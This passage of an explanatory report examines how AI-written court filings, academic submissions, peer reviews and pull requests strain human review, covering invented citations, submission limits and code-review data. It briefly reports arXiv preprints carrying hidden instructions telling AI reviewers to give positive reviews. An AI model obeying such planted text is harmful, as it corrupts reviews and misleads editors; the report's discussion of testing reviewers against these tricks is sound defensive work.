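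Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases involving self-represented people in the 2025–26 fiscal year, up from 477. The court's figures do not link the increase to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026).

### The work behind each filing

AI can increase the work each filing requires as well as the number of filings. Federal judges must read complaints from people representing themselves generously, looking past technical mistakes for a valid claim. If a chatbot suggests ten legal theories and the plaintiff includes them all, the judge may have to deal with each one.

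Complaints with signs of AI also cite more law, with a median of six citations per 1,000 words compared with four before ChatGPT. At those rates, a 5,000-word complaint would have 30 citations instead of 20. If a clerk needs six minutes to find and read each cited passage, checking them would take three hours instead of two.

Software can shorten only some of the work of checking citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds of citation error. A database lookup can detect citations to cases that do not exist and case names that do not match their references. But a person or a program has to read the opinion to detect a wrong page number, a false quotation or a real case that does not support the argument.

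The problem with other filings is their length. The Law Gazette reports that a British tribunal judge received four documents totalling 47 pages from a party who wanted a compensation decision reconsidered. The judge thought AI had written them, found them highly repetitive and said a single document in the party's own words would be easier to understand. *AI-Generated Claims in the Employment Tribunal*, by the barrister Shaniqua McKenzie, describes claims that look comprehensive but lack legal structure and precise facts, which causes difficulties early in the case.

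### Invented citations

The best-known example of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which Roberto Mata sued an airline in New York over an injury from a serving cart. When the airline argued that he had sued too late, his lawyers responded on March 1, 2023, with a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later the airline's lawyers told the court they could not find the decisions.

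In April, Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also invented. After a hearing in June, Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He also dismissed the lawsuit because it was filed too late. The fine came almost four months after the brief, and the other side's lawyers had found the problem. When the other side has no lawyer or doesn't check, the court has to find the fake decisions itself.

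A filing with fake citations can still make a valid case. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they are right on the merits.

Charlotin maintains a public database of such incidents. On October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026). Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports a total of about 712 at the end of 2025, so the database grew by about five cases a day in 2026. Some of the added cases may be older decisions that Charlotin found later.

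Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. The count therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not mention. It can grow because people file more fakes or because judges check more carefully, and readers can't tell which from the count.

#### An invented citation in a court's order

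Judges often sign orders drafted by lawyers. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, apparently written by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two cases that did not exist. When the wife appealed and pointed this out, the husband's lawyer replied with 11 more citations that were either invented or irrelevant. The appeals court threw out the order, fined the lawyer $2,500 and sent the case back without deciding whether the wife should have won.

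The judge evidently barely checked those citations, since looking up either case would have exposed the problem. John Browning, a former Texas appeals judge, thinks more such orders are "frighteningly likely" because judges with heavy caseloads rely on lawyers' drafts, according to Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. The risk therefore extends beyond people who represent themselves.

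### Whether more filings bring more justice

Before AI, people with a valid claim who couldn't afford a lawyer had to write the complaint themselves or give up. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, finds that AI-drafted documents are often clearer than what litigants write themselves, though some contain errors, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. A clear complaint can also save the judge time. In England and Wales, two of the most senior judges have praised AI for helping people without lawyers state their claims, the Law Gazette reports.

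Some of these people do get settlements. Shah and Levy found that among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. Because there were many more cases, the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. The data do not show what the plaintiffs received, and some defendants may have paid a little to avoid a larger legal bill. Dismissals by judges also rose, from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

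Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that had strong signs of AI with others from the same period, again leaving out those on court forms:

| | Signs of AI | No strong signs of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plaintiff not seen earlier in the data | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Plaintiff had a fee waiver for low income | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Case dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
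| Plaintiff won, if the court gave judgment for either side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The differences in fee waivers and wins could easily be due to chance. The other differences suggest that AI brings in new litigants, rather than just helping habitual ones file more, but that the new litigants' cases fail more often. Cohen-Sasson calls this access to drafting without matching access to remedies.

The two studies are compatible. If 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by about one point, which would hardly show up in Shah and Levy's totals.

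The gap in dismissals does not show that using AI hurts a case. People with weaker claims may be more likely to need AI to file at all, and those who edit its drafts carefully may go undetected. Many recent cases were also still open, so the figures overrepresent those that ended quickly. But chatbots may encourage some weak claims. According to Law Gazette's *The low down*, they tend to favour the person asking and are given only one side, so some claimants believe their case is stronger than it is. Someone with a hopeless claim may lose the $405 fee for filing a federal lawsuit.

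The poorest people do not seem to account for the surge. The share of pro se plaintiffs with fee waivers fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT's release to 35.9% after. Still, many people who can pay the $405 filing fee cannot afford a lawyer. A low success rate also doesn't make the successful claims less valuable to the people who brought them.

### What courts have tried

Most federal district courts now require lawyers to say whether they used AI, according to Shah and Levy. That rule depends on honesty, because a detector whose results range from 10% to 98% can't reliably expose someone who lies. A rule about citations is easier to enforce, because a clerk can check them no matter how the person wrote the document. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state court rule that requires people to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are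 accurate.

Courts rarely fine people who represent themselves. In March 2026, federal judge Virginia Kendall in Illinois fined a plaintiff $1,500 for invented case law. At least 24 pro se litigants have had to pay such penalties since mid-2023, according to TechRound, while people filed over 41,000 pro se cases in fiscal year 2025. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers keep filing fakes despite court orders, ethics opinions and training, although there might be even more fakes without these measures.

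Guidance from June 2026 sets a default maximum of three hours, by video, for each interim relief hearing in the British tribunals, according to Mondaq's *The rising trend of interim relief applications*. That allows an hour for the judge to read, half an hour for each side and an hour for the decision. Judges will also limit the length of statements and arguments. With 2,400 applications a year, three-hour hearings would still take 7,200 hours a year, or the full-time work of nearly four judges.

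Canadian judges are considering the same problem. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's highest court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Courts can already require people who repeatedly file hopeless cases to get permission before filing another, but this is less useful against a surge of first-time plaintiffs.

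Courts can also use AI themselves. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that over 60% of federal judges have tried it at least once. But UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found false information in 17% to 33% of answers from specialised AI legal research tools. Newer tools may do better, but a clerk who uses one to check a filing without verifying its answers could miss an invented case or add a new error to an order.

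Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of any of these measures. Certification rules would be fairly easy to test in American courts, because judges in the same courthouse often have different rules and usually receive cases at random. Researchers could check every citation in a sample of filings and compare judges who require certification with those who do not.

### Whether decisions have become worse

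Nobody has yet shown that AI-written filings have made court decisions less accurate overall. The Georgia order shows that a judge can miss an invented citation, but one case can't establish how often this happens. The studies of federal courts measure filings, activity and outcomes, but do not re-examine whether judges decided correctly.

Federal courts have not become noticeably slower. About the same share of pro se cases ended within 180 days as before the pandemic, and cases with lawyers show a similar pattern. British employment tribunals have become slower. But they also have many vacancies and more complex claims, so it is unclear how much of the delay comes from AI.

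The lack of delay in the federal courts is not entirely reassuring, because they have more filings and hardly any more judges. Judges and their staff may have had time to spare or worked longer hours, but they may also have spent less time on each filing, which would be worrying. The case records do not show which of these happened.

Huang found that flooded appeals courts reversed fewer unrelated civil decisions. Researchers could use a similar method to test whether judges in the districts with the largest surge in pro se filings now rule differently in disputes between companies with lawyers. The comparison would be harder this time, because pro se filings in 2025 were above their earlier peak in about 80 of the 94 federal districts, leaving few unaffected courts to compare with.

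## Academic peer review and limits on submissions

Like courts, academic journals take submissions from anyone, but most of the people who read them are unpaid. An editor looks at a new paper first and can turn it down at once, which is called a *desk rejection*. If the paper seems promising, the editor asks a few experts, called *reviewers*, to judge it in detail. They fit this around their own research, and the journals in a field all draw on the same people. A paper that three journals reject in turn can take up the time of six or more reviewers before anyone publishes it.

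In computer science, conferences review and publish much of the research that would go to journals in other fields, and a large conference has to find reviewers for thousands of papers at once. Many researchers also post their papers on *preprint servers* such as arXiv, where volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not review them in depth.

### One journal since ChatGPT

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), the editors of the management journal *Organization Science*, examined 6,957 first submissions to the journal and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They scored each abstract with Pangram, the AI detector that Shah and Levy used on legal complaints. In a sample of about 230 full manuscripts, a high score for the abstract usually meant heavy AI use throughout the paper.

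The journal received 42% more papers between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The earlier period includes the first year after ChatGPT's release, so the comparison probably understates the growth. Papers with little sign of AI became less common while all the other groups grew, and Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI accounts for nearly all of the increase. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because some authors who now use AI would have submitted a paper anyway.

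A comparison between business schools strengthens the conclusion. Many of these schools reward staff for publishing in a fixed list of 24 journals, which includes Organization Science. After the list appeared in 2005, some schools began publishing much more in those journals. The researchers paired 48 schools that had responded strongly with 48 that had similar earlier records but had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, annual submissions per school rose by about 1.2 papers more in the first group than in the second, and the extra papers all showed signs of AI use. Easier drafting seems to add the most papers where careers depend on the number published.

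The abstracts also became harder to read. Their average score on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that penalises long words and long sentences, was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than five years earlier. This says little about the research itself, and the AI-heavy abstracts did better on some other measures, such as giving specific details. The editors' decisions since ChatGPT's release are a better guide to quality:

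| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The last column slightly exaggerates the gap because more of the AI-heavy papers were still waiting for a decision. Among papers that had received a decision after review, editors invited revisions for 23% of those scoring below 30% and 15% of those scoring above 30%.

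AI may not have made these papers worse, since authors with weaker papers may rely on it more. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, they no longer found a statistically detectable link between AI use and the decision. Either way, editors have to read more papers that they will reject.

Organization Science coped with the surge by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. This kept the average load from rising, although some deputies now handle more than 250 papers a year. Almost all the articles the journal publishes still show little sign of AI, and their quality has not visibly suffered so far, but many papers from the surge have not had time to appear in print. Handling the surge has also taken much more unpaid work. The flooded appeals courts that Huang studied could not add judges in this way, and their review seems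 to have suffered.

Other journals may find it harder to recruit so many people. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to Management Science rose 22%, from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025.

### Conference growth and AI-written reviews

The large AI conferences have grown much faster than the journals, and for longer. Liu and Tan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, give these figures for three of them:

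| Conference | Submissions in 2017 | Submissions in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS | 3,240 | 21,575 |
| ICML | 1,676 | 12,107 |
| ICLR | 490 | 11,672 |

The ICLR organisers point out in a post on their 2027 rules that much of this growth came before AI tools could do much research. Newcomers joined the field faster than experts could train them. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference, so these papers added to the reviewing workload but not to the pool of reviewers.

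Some reviewers have responded by having AI write their reviews. Naito cites an estimate, reported in Nature, that AI fully generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Liu and Tan cite research which found that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were written with AI help, and that those reviews gave higher scores. At Organization Science, over 30% of recent reviews show some sign of AI use.

These estimates depend on detection software, and they can't show how much work the reviewer did. An editor can't easily tell whether a reviewer read the paper closely and had a chatbot turn their notes into a report, or uploaded the paper unread and submitted whatever came back (nominal review).

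AI seems to change what reviews cover. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper and adjusted for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI text covered theory more and data less. If this is typical, reviewers may be more likely to miss errors in the data.

The editors found no sign that AI-written reviews changed which papers they rejected, and think they probably gave such reviews less weight. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that fully AI-written reviews raised the chance of rejection by about 15 percentage points or lowered it by nine.

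### Invented references in accepted papers

AI-written papers sometimes cite work that does not exist, as AI-written court filings do. According to Naito, about one in 20 papers that passed peer review at NeurIPS and USENIX Security (a computer security conference) in 2025 had at least two references that AI had probably invented.

Fabricated references are becoming more common elsewhere too. A study described by The Next Web found at least one in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Its 2025 rate is less than a twentieth of the rate at the two conferences, so the rate varies widely with the field and the method of counting. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports an estimate of nearly 150,000 invented references on four preprint servers in 2025.

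Invented references show that errors escape review, but not that reviewers are checking less carefully than before. Reviewers have rarely looked up every reference, and before chatbots they had little reason to, because few authors made up papers. The same amount of checking may miss more errors now that authors make a different kind. To show that reviewers have become less careful, researchers would have to measure how well they catch older kinds of mistake, such as a faulty statistical test, before and after the surge.

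### The proposed "review death spiral"

Liu and Tan argue that the decline could reinforce itself. When reviewers have too many papers, their judgments become less reliable. Weak papers then have a better chance of being accepted by luck, so more authors submit them, and reviewers become even busier. The argument extends an earlier model by Carl Bergstrom and Kevin Gross.

In the model, every author has one paper, whose quality q lies between 0 and 1. Reviewers give it a score equal to q plus a random error, and the conference accepts papers that score above a cutoff. The variance of the error, which measures how unreliable the scores are, is

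σ²(S) = σ₀² × (1 + α × max(0, S/K − 1))

Here S is the share of authors who submit, and K is the share whose papers reviewers can handle properly. σ₀² is the variance when reviewers have enough time, and α sets how quickly overload worsens their scores. An author submits if the chance of acceptance times the value of acceptance is at least c, the cost of preparing a submission.

To illustrate the loop, suppose acceptance is worth 1, the cutoff is a score of 0.6 and the variance starts at 0.06, as in the paper. A weak manuscript of quality 0.3 has an 11% chance of acceptance. Its author holds it back if preparing it takes effort worth 0.20, but submits it if AI cuts that effort to 0.08.

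Enough such papers will overload the reviewers. If the variance doubles and the cutoff stays the same, the weak paper's chance of acceptance rises to 19%, while the chance for a strong paper with a quality of 0.8 falls from 79% to 72%. For an even weaker paper, with a quality of 0.2, the chance rises from 5% to 12%. Its author would not have submitted it before, even with less effort required, but now has a reason to.

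Liu and Tan calculate that this process settles with 53% of authors submitting when the submission cost is 0.20. As AI lowers that cost, the share rises slowly, then jumps to nearly 100% once the cost falls below a threshold. In their scenario for the current trend, the average quality of accepted papers drops from 0.447 to 0.346.

Even after the collapse, accepted papers have a higher average quality than the 0.286 that picking papers at random from all authors would give. Acceptance therefore still carries some information about quality, though much less than before.

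The sudden jump occurs in Liu and Tan's model, which they did not fit to data from any venue, and nobody has observed one at a real conference. Their calculations also assume that the conference accepts a fixed share of submissions. A journal with a fixed number of places would accept a smaller share as submissions rose, which should discourage people from submitting weak papers and slow or stop the spiral.

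### Whether AI-assisted reviewing is necessary

According to Liu and Tan, recruiting more reviewers cannot reverse the collapse. Even if capacity doubles, nearly everyone still submits, because reviewers with enough time still make errors and submitting takes so little effort that it is worth the chance of acceptance. In their model, peer review recovers if the variance of those errors (σ₀²) falls by about half, since weak papers then have little chance of being accepted by luck. Human reviewers are unlikely to become that much more accurate by themselves, so Liu and Tan conclude that AI has to help them.

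Some evidence suggests that AI could review papers. Liu and Tan cite a study in which 30% to 39% of the points in GPT-4's feedback matched those of a human reviewer, about the same overlap as between two human reviewers. In another study, a model trained for reviewing predicted papers' scores with an average error 27% smaller than individual human reviewers' error. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4. But a model that predicts the usual verdict well may still undervalue an unusual paper that reviewers would come to admire.

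"Necessary" is too strong, though. In the model, falling submission costs trigger the collapse, so raising them again is an obvious remedy, but the recovery test covers only extra capacity and more accurate reviews. Liu and Tan reject submission limits partly because unreliable reviews could still cause a collapse with fewer papers. But in their equation, reviewers are never overloaded if S stays below K, so a firm limit on the total would break the loop between volume and accuracy. The model cannot test a per-author limit because each author has only one paper.

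Their estimate of which changes help most is also doubtful. They say they changed the cost, the capacity and the variance by 0.15 each, but the variance starts at 0.06, so it cannot fall by 0.15. The three changes therefore can't have been equal in the way the comparison suggests.

Bhargava and colleagues, who also favour AI-assisted review, identify a risk that matters more in practice, which is that reviewers who consult the same AI model may all make the same mistake. When three reviewers make independent errors, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a third of a single reviewer's. If the AI's influence gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to two thirds, so the three reduce error only as much as one and a half independent reviewers would. AI would have to make each reviewer considerably more accurate to make up for this.

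Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. In July 2025, people found 18 arXiv preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive review. Software can search for hidden text, but authors may find subtler ways to influence the AI. Liu and Tan reply that human reviewers can be manipulated too, and that organisers can test an AI reviewer against known tricks before using it.

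Bhargava and colleagues want journals to run the AI themselves, so that editors know what it does and can measure its errors. The AI would write the first report, the authors could answer it, and human reviewers would then read both. Bhargava and colleagues support this proposal with a mathematical model and say it needs extensive experiments.

### Experiments with AI help for reviewers

ICLR tried a more limited form of help in 2025. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which AI read more than 20,000 reviews and suggested improvements, such as making a vague criticism specific. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. The trial is good evidence that AI can make reviews more useful to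 authors, but more informative reviews are not necessarily more accurate, and revising took reviewers extra time.

Researchers' differing views shaped ICML 2026's rules on AI in peer review. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) sets out two policies. One bans AI from reviewing altogether, and the other allows some uses, such as help with understanding a paper. Comparing papers under the two policies could be informative, but only if the papers and reviewers in each group were similar to begin with.

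AISTATS 2027, a conference on machine learning and statistics, goes further by giving every submission an AI-written review that looks for factual errors. Reviewers and authors discussed the papers until December 3, 2026. Looking for errors is probably a better task for AI than judging importance, since a person can check whether an alleged mistake is real. But as with the patent office's search software, reviewers may not look for errors beyond the AI's list.

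AI can also check papers before reviewers see them. The *LLM feedback* page of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, describes an optional service for the 2026 conference. A tool based on Google's Gemini checked the mathematics and sent its comments only to the authors and the organisers of the service. Authors could correct their mistakes in private, and the committee did not have to decide how far to trust the AI.

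### Limits on submissions

Several organisations have instead restricted how much each person may submit. Their rules count different things, which affects how easily people can get around them:

| Organisation | Limit | What counts towards it | A possible way around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | two papers a month | papers the person submits, including rejected ones | a co-author submits the paper |
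| STOC 2027 | five papers | papers that name the person as an author | leave a contributor's name off |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers, or one without a qualified reviewer among its authors | papers that name the person as an author | add a qualified reviewer who did no work |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | six applications a year | applications that name the person as a lead researcher | name a colleague as lead |

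#### arXiv

arXiv introduced its monthly limit on October 1, 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then doubled again in two years to 40,363. Those 40,363 papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about one for every four or five papers. The category for artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, who adds that arXiv complained of thin papers and of authors slicing one study into several.

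A rejected paper counts toward the limit because moderators have to look at it too. But theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that a paper does not count against an author if a co-author submits it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. A group of five could still post ten papers a month, while someone working alone could post only two. It is too early to say how much the rule has reduced submissions.

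arXiv also punishes careless authors. They risk a year's suspension if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that do not exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). A section chair has to confirm each penalty, and authors can appeal. Times Higher Education quotes a sceptic who points out that thousands of papers a year might qualify, and that judging every case and appeal would take a lot of staff time. The penalty therefore relies on the same scarce capacity that it is supposed to protect, unless the threat alone deters most people.

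In November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, began turning away most papers about AI for about three months. Its director explains that this was to relieve moderators and allow time to write a policy (Cohen, 2026). Rejecting papers by topic takes little effort, but it excludes careful work on AI and does nothing about poor AI-written papers on other subjects.

#### STOC and ICLR

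In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), STOC's committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee therefore limited each author to five submissions and made the submissions public, with the authors' names. Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work.

The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 in earlier editions. The limit did not prevent this increase, though there might have been even more papers without it. The names and videos may still help by discouraging authors from submitting work they cannot defend. But somebody has to watch the videos, and reviewers who can see the names may favour famous researchers. ICLR reveals names only after its reviews are finished, which puts authors' reputations at stake without influencing the reviewers.

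ICLR's organisers say one person could not reasonably contribute to even 20 papers. They set the limit that high because junior researchers in large groups often can't control how many papers their supervisor joins, and a lower limit might have blocked the junior researchers' work. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had more than 20 papers the year before.

The stricter ICLR rule allows each author only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In 2026 about 40% of such papers, or roughly 8% of all submissions, had an author who had submitted more than one. The rule would have removed fewer than that, because each author may keep one. The organisers admit that it may hurt newcomers with several good papers and experts from other fields, and that it gives qualified reviewers an incentive to sell or give away their names as co-authors. But even after the organisers had desk-rejected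 a quarter of the papers it targets, the rest were accepted at about half the rate of other papers.

#### The National Institutes of Health

The NIH, the main US government funder of medical research, also relies on outside scientists to review applications. Since September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications per lead researcher per year. In its notice *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025), the agency explained that AI lets people produce applications fast enough to strain the review process. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round, but only a small share of applications came from people who averaged more than six a year. The limit therefore stops extreme cases but leaves most of the workload unchanged. Revised versions of rejected applications also count toward the limit. A joint application counts toward the limit of every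 lead researcher on it, so the rule may discourage researchers near the limit from collaborating.

### Why a limit per author may not limit the total

A limit on each author restricts the total only if the number of authors is also limited. If there are A authors, each may appear on at most m papers, and a paper has k authors on average, then

total papers ≤ A × m / k

If each author can submit at most five papers and each paper has three authors, 1,000 researchers could submit up to 1,666 papers, almost exactly the number on STOC's list. Another 1,000 researchers would double that maximum. AI makes such growth more likely because it helps people who could not have written a plausible paper in the field before.

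Total submissions can also rise a lot before anyone reaches the limit. If 1,000 people usually submit one paper each, a limit of five would let them use AI to submit five times as many. A limit of one or two would take effect much sooner, but it would also stop productive researchers from submitting good work. Under arXiv's rule, about 20,200 people submitting two papers each would match the record month.

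Charging for each submission avoids the problem of counting authors. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest considering fees that rise with the number of papers an author has under review, much as patent offices charge more for extra claims. Most authors would pay little. Liu and Tan object that fees hurt researchers at poorer institutions, and Gartenberg and colleagues agree that any scheme would have to account for this.

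Limits may improve the average quality of submissions even if they don't reduce the total, because people who have to choose will probably send their best work. But they may send the rest to another conference, where the same reviewers could receive it a few months later. ICLR plans to share data on the effects of its limits, and its reviews are public, so researchers will be able to check whether authors near the limit submitted better papers than before.

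## Software: AI-written code, bug reports and requests for approval

AI has begun to produce code faster than people can read it, and programmers now also have to judge AI-written bug reports and requests from AI agents for permission to act. Software review should still suffer less than other kinds of review when AI multiplies the output, because a programmer can often test a program by running it, while a journal reviewer usually has to trust an experiment's results.

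### Code review at one company

A programmer who wants to change shared software usually opens a *pull request*, a proposal that lists the lines to add, alter or remove. Automated checks run on it, and a colleague reads the change, asks for corrections if necessary and approves it. Someone then *merges* it into the main version. In open-source projects, where anyone may propose a change, the reviewers are *maintainers*, many of them volunteers.

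*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the total had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

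The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
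| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. But most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review. A careful reviewer may find nothing to criticise, so an approval without comment doesn't prove that the review was cursory. Still, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Unless the code had become much better, reviewers were probably giving each change less attention.

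AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than the same author's other pull requests in the same month, after adjusting for size.

It is less clear whether more errors escaped. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But people undo a faulty change only if they notice the fault, and He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the code will be to maintain. The company also gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most, so its experience may not be typical.

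### Public projects and surveys

Reviewers may become less demanding as they get used to AI code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to their latest. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests longer queues rather than more time spent reading.

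Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell during the same months, so reviewers did not become more lenient with everyone. However, the AI agents received updates in 2025, and their code may have deserved the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality and could not rule this out. Planting faulty pull requests would show more clearly than counting approvals whether reviewers had become more lenient with AI-written code.

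Other evidence points in the opposite direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward the rate for human-written pull requests, which held steady at about 14%.

In 40.1% of the agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. Agent code looks well reviewed if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but worse reviewed than human code if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone could reverse the result.

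Merge times are similarly ambiguous. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), developers merged 57.7% of successful agent pull requests within six minutes of their creation. Six minutes is too short for a colleague to study a large change, but the person who merged it may have watched the agent write it. For pull requests that drew a review or comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours.

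Reviewers mostly report more work. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026), 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, though only 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 47% said that about half the time or more, changes were too large to review comfortably.

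DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, reached a similar view from a larger sample, a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals (*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*; DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers describe AI as an amplifier that makes well-run organisations better and struggling ones worse. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the effect as faster delivery, often with less stability. In interviews that Baolin and Harvey describe in *Balancing AI tensions*, engineers often used the time they saved on writing code to check it. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate these drawbacks.

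*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites some of the most alarming figures, which come from Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request more than tripled and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Faros also reported that disciplined teams did as badly as others, which is hard to reconcile with DORA's claim that AI amplifies existing strengths and weaknesses. Faros has a commercial interest, since it sells products for managing engineering teams, and its customers may differ from other companies. But it measured incidents, which He and colleagues could not, so its figures are a reason not to treat stable revert rates as conclusive.

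### AI reviewers and the companies that make them

At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. An AI reviewer can read every change without slowing down, but people have to read its comments. After projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden* (2026). People also submitted about 8% more pull requests, possibly because they expected a quick response. An AI reviewer may therefore improve the code but give maintainers more work.

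OpenAI and Anthropic rely on AI tools to review code that their own models write. OpenAI said in September 2025 that its coding agent, Codex, reviewed the vast majority of the company's pull requests. According to Osmani, Anthropic reported that its Code Review tool raised the share of its pull requests receiving a substantive review from 16% to 54%, and that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong. Anthropic leaves the final approval to a person.

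Both companies sell these products. Anthropic's first figure is still a revealing admission, because it implies that five in six changes had previously received little more than a glance. The second figure measures false alarms, not the faults the tool missed.

Different tools seem to find different faults. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places in the code that they flagged, 93.4% were each flagged by only one reviewer. This suggests that AI reviewers may not all make the same mistakes, which Bhargava and colleagues worried about in journals. But the overlap would also be low if many of the findings were false alarms, so somebody has to check which were real.

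### What automated tests can check

An *automated test* is a short program that runs part of the software with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A test for a shop's website might check that two $10 items and a $5 delivery charge come to $25. Once someone has written the test, it can run on every later change in seconds. For the errors it covers, it cuts the per-item load to almost nothing.

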